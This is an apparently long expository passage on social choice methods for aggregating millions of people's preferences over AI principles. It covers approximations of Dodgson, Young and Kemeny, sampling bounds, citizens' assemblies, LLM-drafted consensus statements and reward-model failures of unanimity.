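Dodgson's rule is harder to approximate. Covey and Homan (2018), in *Efficient, deterministic voting rules that approximate Dodgson and Young scores*, estimate a principle's score by repeatedly making the change that takes the fewest swaps per useful vote gained. Suppose truthfulness trails privacy and friendliness, and one person ranks both directly above it. Moving truthfulness up two places gains a vote against each, so each swap gains one useful vote. In someone else's ranking, truthfulness may first have to pass a principle that it already beats, so two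 swaps gain only one useful vote. The method makes the first change, updates the number of votes truthfulness still needs against each rival, and continues until it beats them all.

For *m* principles, the result is at least the true Dodgson score and at most ln *m* + 1 times that score. It is exact whenever Homan and Hemaspaandra's earlier method would have labelled its answer "definitely". With 200 principles, the maximum factor is about 6.3, so a principle that needs 100,000 swaps could receive a score of nearly 630,000 and lose to one that needs 600,000. A fundamentally better guarantee is unlikely, because approximating the score within some smaller logarithmic factor is NP-hard.

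Young's rule depends on finding the largest group of people among whom a principle beats every rival. Covey and Homan cite a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that approximating the size of this group within any constant factor is NP-hard. Their own greedy method instead approximates, within a logarithmic factor, the number of people who must be removed to leave such a group. The two measures describe the same problem, but the same error can be small by one and large by the other. Suppose the largest suitable group among 1,000 people has ten members, and a program finds a group of one. It has removed 999 people instead of 990, which is less than 1 per cent too many, but its group is a tenth of the largest possible size.

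An easy rule can also approximate a hard one even if it wasn't designed to. The maximin rule elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is best. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, prove that the winner's Dodgson score is at most *m*² times the lowest Dodgson score, where *m* is the number of alternatives. With 200 principles, the factor is 40,000, so this guarantee excludes only extremely poor choices.

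### Adopting the approximation as the rule

*Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (McCabe-Dansted, 2010) says that approximating a value within some error is "not meaningful when selecting a winner". People who agreed to Dodgson's rule could reasonably object if an approximation elected someone other than the rule's winner.

One reply is that an approximation is also a voting rule, which a developer could openly adopt. Covey and Homan defend theirs this way, comparing it to an auction in which an organiser offers people money to change their rankings, and the alternative that costs least to turn into a majority favourite wins. An approximation can also have good properties that Dodgson's rule lacks. Caragiannis and colleagues designed several such approximations in 2010. One runs in polynomial time, stays within a logarithmic factor of the Dodgson score and is monotonic, which means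 that moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

McCabe-Dansted defends a rule that Fishburn proposed in 1977, which allows fractions in Dodgson's score, as if part of a person could change their ranking. Because the score no longer has to count whole people, a linear programme can compute it in polynomial time. The change also fixes a defect in Dodgson's rule, under which replacing every person with two identical copies can change the winner. McCabe-Dansted argues that the fractional rule expresses the idea behind Dodgson's rule better than the usual version does.

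One of McCabe-Dansted's own variants stays closer to Dodgson's rule but keeps that defect. It picked the Dodgson winner in all but one of 43 million simulated elections with up to 25 alternatives. McCabe-Dansted also proves a limit, for a fixed number of alternatives, on how far the scores under either rule can fall below Dodgson's. With five alternatives, the limit is 261 swaps, which would hardly matter among ten million people. With 200 alternatives, the limit has 376 digits and is too large to guarantee anything.

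Openly adopting an approximation answers the objection only if the developer specifies the whole procedure before seeing the votes. Phung and Hamel recommend running several approximate methods and keeping the ranking with the fewest disagreements. This is sensible when the aim is to get close to Kemeny, but the winner may depend on which methods the developer chose to run. Under Copeland, all three principles in the example with 100 people tie at one win each, so the tie-break alone decides the order.

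### Easier rules that respect majorities

A developer can also choose a rule that is easy to compute. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2026), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, describe several such rules that use the margins in the pairwise matrix and always elect the alternative that beats every other, if there is one.

- **Schulze's rule** compares chains of victories, each as strong as its smallest margin. In the example with 100 people, truthfulness beats privacy by 20 and privacy beats friendliness by 18, so truthfulness has a chain of strength 18 to friendliness. Friendliness beats truthfulness directly by only 16, so truthfulness wins. For 200 principles, a standard method finds the strongest chains in about eight million steps.
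- **Ranked pairs** accepts victories from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts the margins of 20 and 18 and skips the one of 16, which gives the Kemeny ranking.
- **River** works in the same order but also skips a victory over any alternative that has already suffered an accepted defeat. Again truthfulness wins.

The winner under each of these rules can be defended against the objection that a majority prefers some rival. A chain of majority victories leads from the winner to that rival, and each victory in the chain is at least as strong as the rival's victory over the winner.

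These rules can still disagree sharply with Kemeny, because they preserve a larger majority where Kemeny can contradict it to preserve several smaller ones. Suppose 100 people rank four principles. Truthfulness beats both friendliness and brevity by 61 to 39, privacy beats truthfulness by 60 to 40, friendliness and brevity each beat privacy by 58 to 42, and friendliness beats brevity by 51 to 49. Every cycle includes privacy's victory over truthfulness. Kemeny contradicts only that majority, which has a margin of 20, and ranks truthfulness first and privacy last. The three easier rules preserve that majority and elect privacy. The ranking from ranked pairs contradicts the two smaller majorities against privacy, whose margins add up to 32.

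Switching from Kemeny to any other rule also means giving up respect for majorities, equal treatment of alternatives or consistency. Phung and Hamel cite a 1978 theorem by Young and Levenglick, which shows that only Kemeny has all three. Consistency means that if two groups separately arrive at the same ranking, pooling their votes gives that ranking too. Under Schulze or ranked pairs, two countries could agree on a ranking of principles and then get a different one when the developer pools their votes. The developer in the running example wants a full ranking, but River produces a winner and a tree of defeats, which can leave many pairs of principles unordered.

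### Maximal lotteries

Another easy rule gives each alternative a probability instead of choosing one outright. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p(x), adding up to 1, such that for every alternative y

the sum over x of p(x) × margin of x over y ≥ 0

If the developer draws an alternative from this lottery and compares it with any fixed rival, on average at least as many people prefer the drawn alternative as prefer the rival. Such a lottery always exists. For 200 principles, the developer can find one by solving a linear programme with 200 unknowns, without searching through rankings. If one alternative beats every other, the lottery gives it probability 1.

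In the example with 100 people, the lottery gives friendliness a 37 per cent chance, truthfulness 33 per cent and privacy 30 per cent. Friendliness has the best chance even though the Kemeny ranking puts it last. Maximal lotteries are consistent in one sense, because Brandl, Brandt and Seedig showed in 2016 that a lottery which is right for each of two populations is also right for both together. But the developer has to leave the outcome to chance, and people may not accept a principle when another draw could have picked a different one.

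### How ties bring the difficulty back

Ranked pairs and River take majorities in order of size, so they need a way to order equal margins. Equal margins are likely even in a vote of ten million. If everyone ranks every principle, each margin is an even number up to ten million, which leaves about five million possible values. If the 19,900 margins were drawn uniformly at random from these values, about 40 pairs would be equal. Real margins are likely to cluster, which would produce more ties.

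A fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, keeps the computation fast, but it can favour some principles before anyone has voted. To treat all principles alike, the developer could accept every principle that wins under at least one ordering of the ties. For ranked pairs, deciding whether a principle wins in this sense is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. With few ties, a program could try all the orderings, but their number can double with each additional tie.

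Döring and colleagues show that River avoids this difficulty because it accepts at most one defeat for each alternative. Suppose truthfulness, friendliness and brevity all beat privacy by the same margin, and no other margin is as large. Whichever victory comes first eliminates privacy, so a program can record that privacy loses under every tie-break without listing all the tie-breaks. Their algorithm goes through the majorities once and tracks whether each alternative is defeated under every tie-break, some or none. It finds all possible winners in polynomial time, but if there are several, the developer still needs a way to choose among them.

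## Asking a sample instead of everyone

A developer can find the Borda winner among 200 principles by asking about 19,000 randomly chosen people, if the result is not close. The number is the same for a population of ten million as for one of eight billion. Sampling mainly saves people's time, because a computer needs only minutes to add up ten million rankings. But a sample cannot settle a close result, it can mislead if some kinds of people are less likely to answer, and it leaves most people without a say.

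### How many people are enough

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, ask how many votes a developer must draw at random to find the winner with probability at least 1 − δ. Their only assumption about how opinion is distributed is that the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that must change for the winner to change, is at least a fraction ε of all votes. Some such assumption is necessary because if a single vote decides the outcome, the sample will probably miss it.

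Approval voting shows why the population's size drops out. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve truthfulness. Anyone the developer draws at random then has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, in a town of ten thousand or a country of ten million. How far the sample's approval rate strays from 60 per cent depends on the number of draws. For *k* draws, a standard concentration bound puts the chance of an error of *t* or more at no more than

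2e^(−2kt²)

If the margin of victory is ε, the winner's approval rate is at least ε higher than any rival's. The sample therefore finds the right winner if every rate is accurate to within ε/3, since the winner can lose at most a third of the gap and a rival can gain at most a third. Each of the *m* principles is another opportunity for a larger error, so the chance that at least one occurs is no more than 2m × e^(−2kε²/9). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound that Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, publishes for approval:

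k = (9/(2ε²)) × ln(2m/δ)

The same formula works for Borda, because the score each person's ranking gives a principle can also be scaled to between 0 and 1. The table uses 200 principles, ten million people and a 1 per cent chance of error.

| Margin of victory | People who would have to change their votes | Sufficient sample | Minimum for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 19,100 | 95 |
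| 1% | 100,000 | 477,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 47.7 million | 238,000 |

At a margin of 0.1 per cent, the formula gives a sample size larger than the population, so the developer might as well ask everyone. Developers' own exercises have involved about a thousand people. Even with perfectly random sampling, the formula would give a margin of about 22 per cent for a sample of that size.

The sample sizes in the third column are sufficient, but they may be much larger than necessary. For approval, Bhattacharyya and Dey allow each rate to be wrong by half the gap instead of a third, which lowers the first two figures to about 8,500 and 212,000. The last column comes from a lower bound in Dey's thesis. In the 5 per cent row, for example, no method can reliably tell a population that splits 55 to 45 from one that splits 45 to 55 if it samples fewer people than the last column shows. This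 bound applies even with two options, so the sample size needed for 200 principles lies somewhere between the two columns.

### How the voting rule changes the sample

Under plurality, where each person votes for one option, the number of options does not affect how large a sample is sufficient. *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022) gives a sufficient sample size of (3/ε²) × ln(2/δ), where ε is the margin of victory and δ is the probability of predicting the wrong winner. For a 5 per cent margin and a 1 per cent probability of error, this is about 6,400 people, whether there are three options or three million. The number of options doesn't matter because vote shares add up to 100 per cent, so most options on a long list must have very little support, and an option with 0.1 per cent of the vote is extremely unlikely to get 10 per cent of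 a large sample.

Under approval or Borda, all 200 principles can have roughly equal and substantial support, and adding more principles makes the sample more likely to overstate support for at least one. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of principles, *m*, so going from 200 principles to 40,000 increases it by half. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for both rules. It is also unavoidable for every rule that always elects an alternative that beats all the others, including Kemeny and Dodgson.

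Instant-runoff voting, which they call single transferable vote, has a much worse bound. The rule counts ranked ballots in rounds, each time removing the last-placed option and transferring its ballots to the next choice. The sufficient sample is

(3m²/ε²) × (m ln 2 + ln(2m/δ))

For 200 principles and a 5 per cent margin, this sample is about seven billion people. Small errors can add up over 199 rounds, so the proof requires each estimate to be accurate to within ε/m, which produces the factor m². The developer also doesn't know which principles will remain in a given round, so the proof covers all 2^200 possible sets of remaining principles, which produces the term m ln 2. Instant-runoff voting may need far fewer people than this, since Bhattacharyya and Dey's only lower bound for it is the one for two options.

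### When the outcome is a ranking or a model

The developer in the running example wants a full ranking of the principles. Applying the concentration bound to all 19,900 pairs shows that about 76,000 complete rankings are enough to estimate every entry in the pairwise matrix to within one percentage point, with 99 per cent probability. The developer still has to search for the Kemeny ranking.

Sampling can make the search harder, because errors in narrow majorities can create cycles that do not exist in the population. In the earlier example, each person had a 50.5 per cent chance of ordering two neighbouring principles correctly, and the majorities among ten million people would almost certainly contain no cycles. In a sample of 19,000, the majority would order about one in twelve neighbouring pairs incorrectly.

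If the outcome is a trained model, it has to handle an unlimited number of questions, and nobody can answer them all. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats the data as a sample of both people and questions, in which each item records one person's answer to one question. For questions with two possible answers, the sample needed to find a policy that agrees with the population nearly as often as possible is

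|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here *c* is a constant, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible outcomes is. It is the largest number of questions for which the developer could produce every possible combination of answers. For example, V is 200 if the developer can adopt or reject each of 200 principles independently, but at most 1 if it must choose between two fixed packages of principles.

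The sample size in the formula again doesn't depend on the population's size, but it grows with the model's flexibility, because a very flexible model can match the quirks of the people in the sample instead of the views of the population. Modern language models are flexible enough that the formula could call for an enormous amount of data. However, the formula gives an amount that is sufficient, and a particular model may need far less.

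### Close results

The required sample stays the same size as the population grows only if the margin stays a fixed fraction of the vote. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a result by Xia that, when votes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the margin of victory under most common rules is very likely to be proportional either to the number of people or to its square root. For ten million people, the square root is about 3,200 votes, or 0.03 per cent of the total. At that margin, even the minimum in the last column of the table rises to about 2.4 million draws, and if the margin keeps growing with the square root, the minimum doubles when the population doubles.

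Close results are likely with 200 principles. A 5 per cent margin under Borda means that people on average rank the winner about ten places above the runner-up. If the principles' average positions were spread evenly between 50th and 150th, the winner and runner-up would be only half a place apart. The margin would be at most about 0.25 per cent, and the formula would give a sample size of more than seven million people.

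The developer will not know the margin beforehand but can estimate it from a sample. For Borda, Dey gives a sample size of (12/ε²) × ln(2m/δ), which is enough to estimate the margin to within a third of its size plus a fraction ε of the vote. With ε at 5 per cent, the sample is about 51,000 people. If the estimated margin is small, the developer can ask more people or treat the leading principles as tied.

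### People who do not answer or cannot be drawn

All of these formulas assume that everyone in the sample answers. Suppose 52 per cent of people prefer truthfulness to privacy and the other 48 per cent prefer privacy. If half of the first group and 55 per cent of the second reply, privacy wins with 50.4 per cent of the replies, and a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in this wrong answer.

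Dey and colleagues work out how much bias a plurality vote can tolerate. They measure it by γ, the largest difference between any group's share of the population and its share of the draws. The required sample is of the order of

(1/(ε − γ)²) × ln(1/δ)

as long as γ is much smaller than ε. A bias of a tenth of the margin adds nearly a quarter to the sample, and as the bias approaches the margin the requirement grows without limit. In the example, the margin of victory is 2 percentage points and the bias is about 2.4, so no number of replies is enough.

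A mass vote has the same weakness. If ten million people voted with the participation pattern above, privacy would win by about 76,000 votes. If everyone in a random sample of 5,800 people answered, the sample would identify the right winner at least 99 per cent of the time. The ten million people in the running example could also be volunteers from a much larger population that the AI system affects. In that case, the size of the group would be little evidence of how well it represents that population.

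To draw people at random, the developer also needs a list, or some other way of giving everyone a known chance of selection. Many countries have electoral rolls or population registers, but no list covers the whole world. A developer's list of its own users leaves out people who never use the system but are affected by it.

The developer could draw from national lists and weight each country by its population. It would need a far larger sample if it instead let each country pick a winner and then counted countries. Dey and colleagues study this kind of election, in which the candidate who wins the most districts wins overall. The developer needs enough districts and enough people in each, so the sample grows roughly with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the margin. At a 5 per cent margin, that is an extra factor of 400.

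### Small minorities

A sample large enough to find the winner may contain almost nobody from a small group. Among 19,100 people drawn from ten million, a community of 1,000 would have two members on average, and about one such sample in seven would include none. In a community of 10,000, the developer would need replies from about 400 members to estimate the community's support for a principle to within five percentage points. A simple random sample of the whole population would need about 400,000 people to include that many.

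Sampling extra people from the community and giving each less weight in the total is much cheaper, but the developer has to know who belongs to the community. Better estimates also do not protect a minority from being outvoted, which can happen just as easily when everyone votes. That protection has to come from the voting rule, for example a proportional one.

### Panels chosen by lot

Even a perfectly accurate sample is open to the objection that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In a sample of 19,100 from ten million people, each person has about a one in 520 chance of taking part. The developer can tell everyone else that the sample included people with similar views, but this is different from asking them.

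Supporters of citizens' assemblies reply that an equal chance of selection is also a form of political equality. In an assembly, a randomly chosen group studies and discusses an issue on behalf of the public. Members can spend days on a question, whereas someone with one vote in ten million has little reason to study 200 principles. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) mentions assemblies on climate change in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom, and one on abortion in Ireland.

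They also examine how well a panel's decision serves people who are not on it. In their model, people and alternatives are points in a space, and an alternative costs each person their distance from it. The panel chooses the alternative with the lowest total cost to its own members. Distortion is the expected cost of that choice to the whole population, divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case. A uniformly random panel achieves a distortion of at most 1 + ε with a size of the order of

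(1/ε²) × ln(m/ε)

This result requires no margin of victory, because choosing the second-best alternative does little harm if it is almost as good for people as the best. With the constants in the proof and 200 principles, the choice of a 129-person panel has an expected cost of at most twice the minimum. Coming within 10 per cent of the minimum takes about 15,700 people. Again, these numbers are sufficient, but smaller panels may be enough. In tests on American and Austrian survey data, the average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to up to 40 people. However, the tests used characteristics such as sex and education to estimate how close people were, which assumes that similar people want similar things.

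Random selection has an advantage over a panel that the developer picks by a fixed rule. For any small fixed panel, there can be two alternatives that its members find almost equally good but that differ greatly for everyone else, and the panel's choice can leave the population with nearly five times the minimum possible dissatisfaction. If everyone has an equal chance of selection, the expected dissatisfaction is never more than three times the minimum, however many alternatives there are.

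A random draw can still go badly wrong. If 129 people out of ten million want one principle and everyone else wants another, the panel could consist of exactly those 129, although the chance is negligible. An algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture rules out such extremes. For a panel of *k* people, it finds the tightest cluster containing a *k*th of the population, picks one member at random, sets the rest of the cluster aside and repeats. Everyone keeps an equal chance of selection, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no panel of three or more can choose an alternative whose total distance from the population is more than 127 times the minimum. The guarantee is loose, and the algorithm requires data on the relevant characteristics of everyone in the population, which makes the lack of a worldwide list an even greater obstacle.

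Low distortion means that a panel's choice suits people reasonably well, but they may still refuse to accept the panel's authority. The Irish assembly is weak evidence on this point because it led to a referendum, in which the whole electorate voted on the issue before abortion became legal. The result cannot show whether voters would have accepted the same change if the assembly alone had decided it.

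A developer could copy the Irish arrangement by asking a panel to draft a set of principles and then putting the set to a vote of all ten million people. Each person would answer one yes-or-no question instead of ranking 200 principles. The panel would no longer make the final decision, but the result would again depend on who chose to vote.

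## When a language model writes the options and predicts the votes

If a language model drafts the principles, the developer no longer has a fixed list of 200. Even with two plausible choices for each word of a 50-word principle, a model could write about 10^15 different texts. People cannot vote on all of these, and no program can build a pairwise matrix for them. The developer can instead have a model search for promising texts and predict how people would vote on them. Counting the predicted votes is easy, but the quality of the result depends on how good the drafts are and how accurate the predictions are.

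### Drafting a proportional set of statements

Fish and colleagues proposed a method called generative social choice in 2024, in which a program repeatedly puts two kinds of question to a language model. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, define them as follows:

- A **discriminative query** asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, for example from 1 to 6.
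- A **generative query** names a group of people, a rating and a word limit. It asks for the statement within the limit that the most people in the group would rate at least that highly.

The program uses the answers to fill a slate, a set of statements with a fixed total length. Each person controls an equal share of the words. Suppose 100 people share 200 words, so each controls two. Of these people, 60 care only about truthfulness, 30 only about privacy and 10 only about friendliness. Nobody gives the top rating to a statement shorter than 20 words.

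The program starts with the top rating and has the model write very short statements, then longer ones. At 20 words, the model produces a statement about truthfulness that 60 people would give the top rating. The statement needs only ten people's shares, so the program adds it to the slate, assigns ten of its supporters to it and sets those ten aside. It then repeats the process with the other 90 people. If no statement has enough supporters to cover it with their shares, the program accepts a lower rating and tries again. In this example, the final slate has six statements about truthfulness, three about privacy and one about friendliness.

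If the model answers every query perfectly, and a group's share of the words is enough for a statement that all its members rate 5 or higher, then at least one member is assigned a statement they rate 5 or higher. Before accepting ratings below 5, the program queries the model for a statement of that length. If the whole group is still waiting, the model finds a statement with at least as many supporters as the group has members, and those supporters' combined share of the words is enough to include it. The program therefore can't accept lower ratings until someone in the group has a statement they rate 5 or higher.

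A stronger guarantee would rule out any group that is entitled to a statement all its members prefer to the ones they were assigned. Boehmer and colleagues note that a slate meeting this guarantee may not exist, and that deciding whether one does is NP-hard. Their weaker guarantee avoids this problem. However, the generative query still requires the best of all possible texts, and nobody can confirm that the model has found it.

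### Allowing for the model's mistakes

The 2025 version of the method works with imperfect answers, at the price of a weaker guarantee. It allows for four errors:

- Predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points.
- A draft may win only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would win.
- Those supporters may rate the draft δ points lower than the program asked for.
- The model may search only among texts up to a fraction μ of the word limit, because GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the experiments, often wrote less than it was allowed.

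The guarantee then covers only groups at least 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and only complaints about a gap of more than 2β + δ points. If β and δ are both one point and γ and μ are both 0.8, a group needs 56 per cent more members, and the gap must exceed three points on a six-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap in every case. In simulations with random errors, their method did much better than this worst case.

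They also tried it on real opinions: three sets of 80 online drug reviews, and comments by 41 people in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates, of about 160 words each, scored 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. Fourteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

The scores are weak evidence that people would feel represented, because GPT-4o predicted them and nobody asked the people themselves. The prompt for these predictions differed from the one used to build the slates, and the two sets of predictions did not correlate closely. For the obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote from the topic alone, without the reviews, scored 3.15, not far below the method's 3.39. Boehmer and colleagues also found that the drafts got worse when the model wrote for many people with diverse opinions, which would be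 a serious problem with ten million people.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for one statement that a small group can endorse. Participants first write down their opinions on a question. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), one language model drafts group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person. It combines the rankings with Schulze's rule, which takes only about 33,000 steps for 32 drafts. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

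Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided after using the system, but Tessler and colleagues found no such effect when people only shared their opinions. Because the participants worked in small groups, the experiment does not show that a single statement could satisfy thousands or millions of people.

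Voting on drafts also leaves the model with a great deal of influence over the outcome. If none of the 32 drafts protects privacy, no voting rule can select one that does. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, describe this as a new form of agenda control. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system that gives each participant an AI representative, which can add a statement if an important position seems to be missing. The representatives then rank all the statements, and Schulze's rule picks the winner. This reduces the influence of any central model, but participants depend on their representatives to notice missing positions and to rank the statements as the participants would.

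Blair and Larson apply fairness while the text is being written. They represent each person by a language model that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). One version of their method finds a lottery over complete texts that is fair in the sense that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off.

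Finding this lottery takes time polynomial in the number of complete texts, but that number grows exponentially with their length. Blair and Larson tested it with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible texts. With 50 steps there would be about 7 × 10^23 texts. To produce a single statement, they searched only some of the possible texts for the one that best suits the least satisfied person. By that measure, their statements did better than the Habermas Machine's.

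Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to measure it, since each procedure partly creates its own result. They would use these systems to help people understand one another and reconsider their own views, but not to make binding decisions. A developer who trains a model on the winning statement would go further than they recommend.

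### What the predictions cost

Language model providers usually charge by the token. Suppose the price is $2 per million input tokens and the model reads 1,000 tokens for each prediction, including the person's views and the proposed principle. Predicting ten million people's ratings of 200 principles takes two billion predictions and costs about $4 million. A random sample of 19,100 people is large enough if the margin of victory is 5 per cent, and predicting their ratings costs about $7,600.

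Even the larger sum is small compared with the time it would take to ask everyone. At ten seconds per rating, ten million people would together spend more than five million hours rating 200 texts each.

If the model also drafts the texts, it has to predict votes on many drafts that are never adopted. Boehmer and colleagues' program used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens per slate, or $19 to $51 at the assumed price. That is at least 120,000 tokens per person. If usage grew in proportion to the number of people, a slate for ten million people would cost at least $2.4 million.

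A small specialised model could make predictions much faster than a general-purpose one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary of a public discussion. It took about 0.03 seconds per prediction, so a hundred copies could make two billion predictions in a week. Most general-purpose models took more than eight seconds per prediction, so a hundred copies would need more than five years.

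The same work compared these predictions with people's actual ratings. The correlation never exceeded 0.4 for the general-purpose models and was about 0.48 for the specialised one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Newer models may do better. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a large total, but if a model consistently overestimates support for privacy, adding more people does not correct this, just as it does not correct a biased sample.

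### A reward model that overrules everyone

A developer can avoid predicting individual ratings by fitting one reward model for the whole population, which needs to score each text only once. If the model can give every text any score, its ranking matches Borda's and never contradicts a unanimous preference. But actual reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one text also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which adds up weighted features can rank one text above another even though everyone prefers the second. This can happen under the standard Bradley–Terry fit and many similar methods.

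Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this happens in an example with one person and three responses. Suppose the person values friendliness twice as much as truthfulness:

| Response | Truthfulness | Friendliness | Person's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

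The person prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose also that the squares of the two weights in the reward model must add up to 1. The two comparisons involving A depend almost entirely on truthfulness, and predicting them confidently improves the fit most. The best fit therefore gives truthfulness a weight of almost 1 and friendliness a weight of about 0.004. As a result, the model scores C below B, although the only person consulted prefers C to B.

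When several people disagree about responses, fitting a model to their preferences keeps its weights small even without an explicit limit. A large difference in score between two responses is a confident prediction about which one people will prefer, and some people's choices will contradict it. Common or large differences between responses then determine most of the fit, and the model can get a small difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it.

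More flexible models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur with just three people when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. They also prove this for simple neural networks of any fixed width, with suitable limits on their parameters. These results do not establish how often the problem occurs.

Ten million people will rarely agree unanimously, but the theorem also applies when the "voters" are principles, so a reply could be more helpful and less toxic than another and still receive a lower reward. Halpern and colleagues regard unanimity as a minimum requirement because every standard voting method meets it when free to rank the alternatives in any order.

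Several remedies are possible. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that always respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking whenever weighted features can produce it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another way to fit the weights. In tests on artificial and real data, this method violated the two conditions less often than the standard fit did. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard fit and change the data. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the model respects unanimity if the compared responses differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often. But the model can still depart from the majority's ranking.

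### Paraphrases that change the winner

Language models can easily produce many versions of the same answer, and standard reward learning treats each one as a separate alternative. In the earlier five-person example, privacy beat truthfulness under Borda by 7 points to 6. Suppose a model adds three paraphrases of the truthful response, which everyone considers as good as the original. If a tie gives each response half a point, each truthful response now has 13.5 points and privacy has 13, so truthfulness wins even though nobody has changed their mind.

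In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. The four truthful responses together then count about as much as one did before, and privacy wins again. They prove that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores under their method, as long as people's preferences also change little between similar responses. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than theirs.

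The developer still has to decide which texts count as similar. "Never lie" and "never mislead" could be two versions of one principle or two principles that people rate very differently. In the 2023 exercise, researchers merged similar statements by hand. Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without anyone having to judge similarity, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close it is to the original.

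### Minority opinions in summaries

Bias can also enter before any vote, when a model condenses thousands of comments into a short text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on this task. For two questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The specialised model then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

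Opinions that people described as unusual scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When a program instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

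Part of the gap may arise because the scoring model is worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary. A lower score could also be fair. Under a proportional rule, an opinion held by 1 per cent of people would get two words of a 200-word summary, which is hardly enough to represent it as fully as a common one. To find out whether minorities get less than their share, researchers would have to compare the space each opinion receives with the number of people who hold it.

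Giving a model more opinions may not improve its summaries much. In the main test, the summaries' scores improved until a model received about 100 opinions and then levelled off. A developer with ten million comments would have to summarise them in groups and then combine the summaries, and a rare opinion could disappear at either stage.

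## Getting enough information from each person

People take far longer to rank 200 principles than a computer takes to count the results. Sorting the principles takes about 1,250 yes-or-no questions per person. The minimum for any series of such questions is about 1,245, because each answer can at best halve the number of rankings that a person might hold. Even at five seconds per question, half the time assumed earlier, that is 1.7 hours per person, or about 17 million hours for ten million people. A processor could count their rankings in under four minutes.

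Developers can save most of this time by asking for less than a full ranking. A few answers from each person may be enough to find the winner of a vote, but they may not show how strongly people care about the result.

### What each voting rule needs to know

The communication complexity of a voting rule is the number of bits that people must send, in the worst case, to identify the winner with certainty using the best possible series of questions. One bit is one yes-or-no answer. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) argues that this number may matter more in practice than computing time, because people have to answer the questions while machines do the computing.

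In 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm worked out how the number grows for most common rules. In the table, *n* is the number of people and *m* the number of alternatives. The last column ignores constant factors, so it gives only a rough scale.

| Rule | Total bits grow in proportion to | Per person, for 200 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | 8 |
| Instant-runoff voting | n (log m)² | 58 |
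| Bucklin (lists of top choices lengthen until one alternative is on more than half of them) | nm | 200 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | 1,500 |

Borda takes little computation, but in the worst case it needs everyone's full ranking, because any detail of a ranking could decide a close result.

Instant-runoff voting needs much less if the developer asks questions as the count proceeds. Everyone starts by naming a favourite. When a principle drops out, only the people who currently support it name a new favourite among those that remain. The last-placed of *k* principles has at most a *k*th of the support, so with 200 principles the average number of answers per person is at most

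1 + 1/200 + 1/199 + … + 1/3 ≈ 5.4

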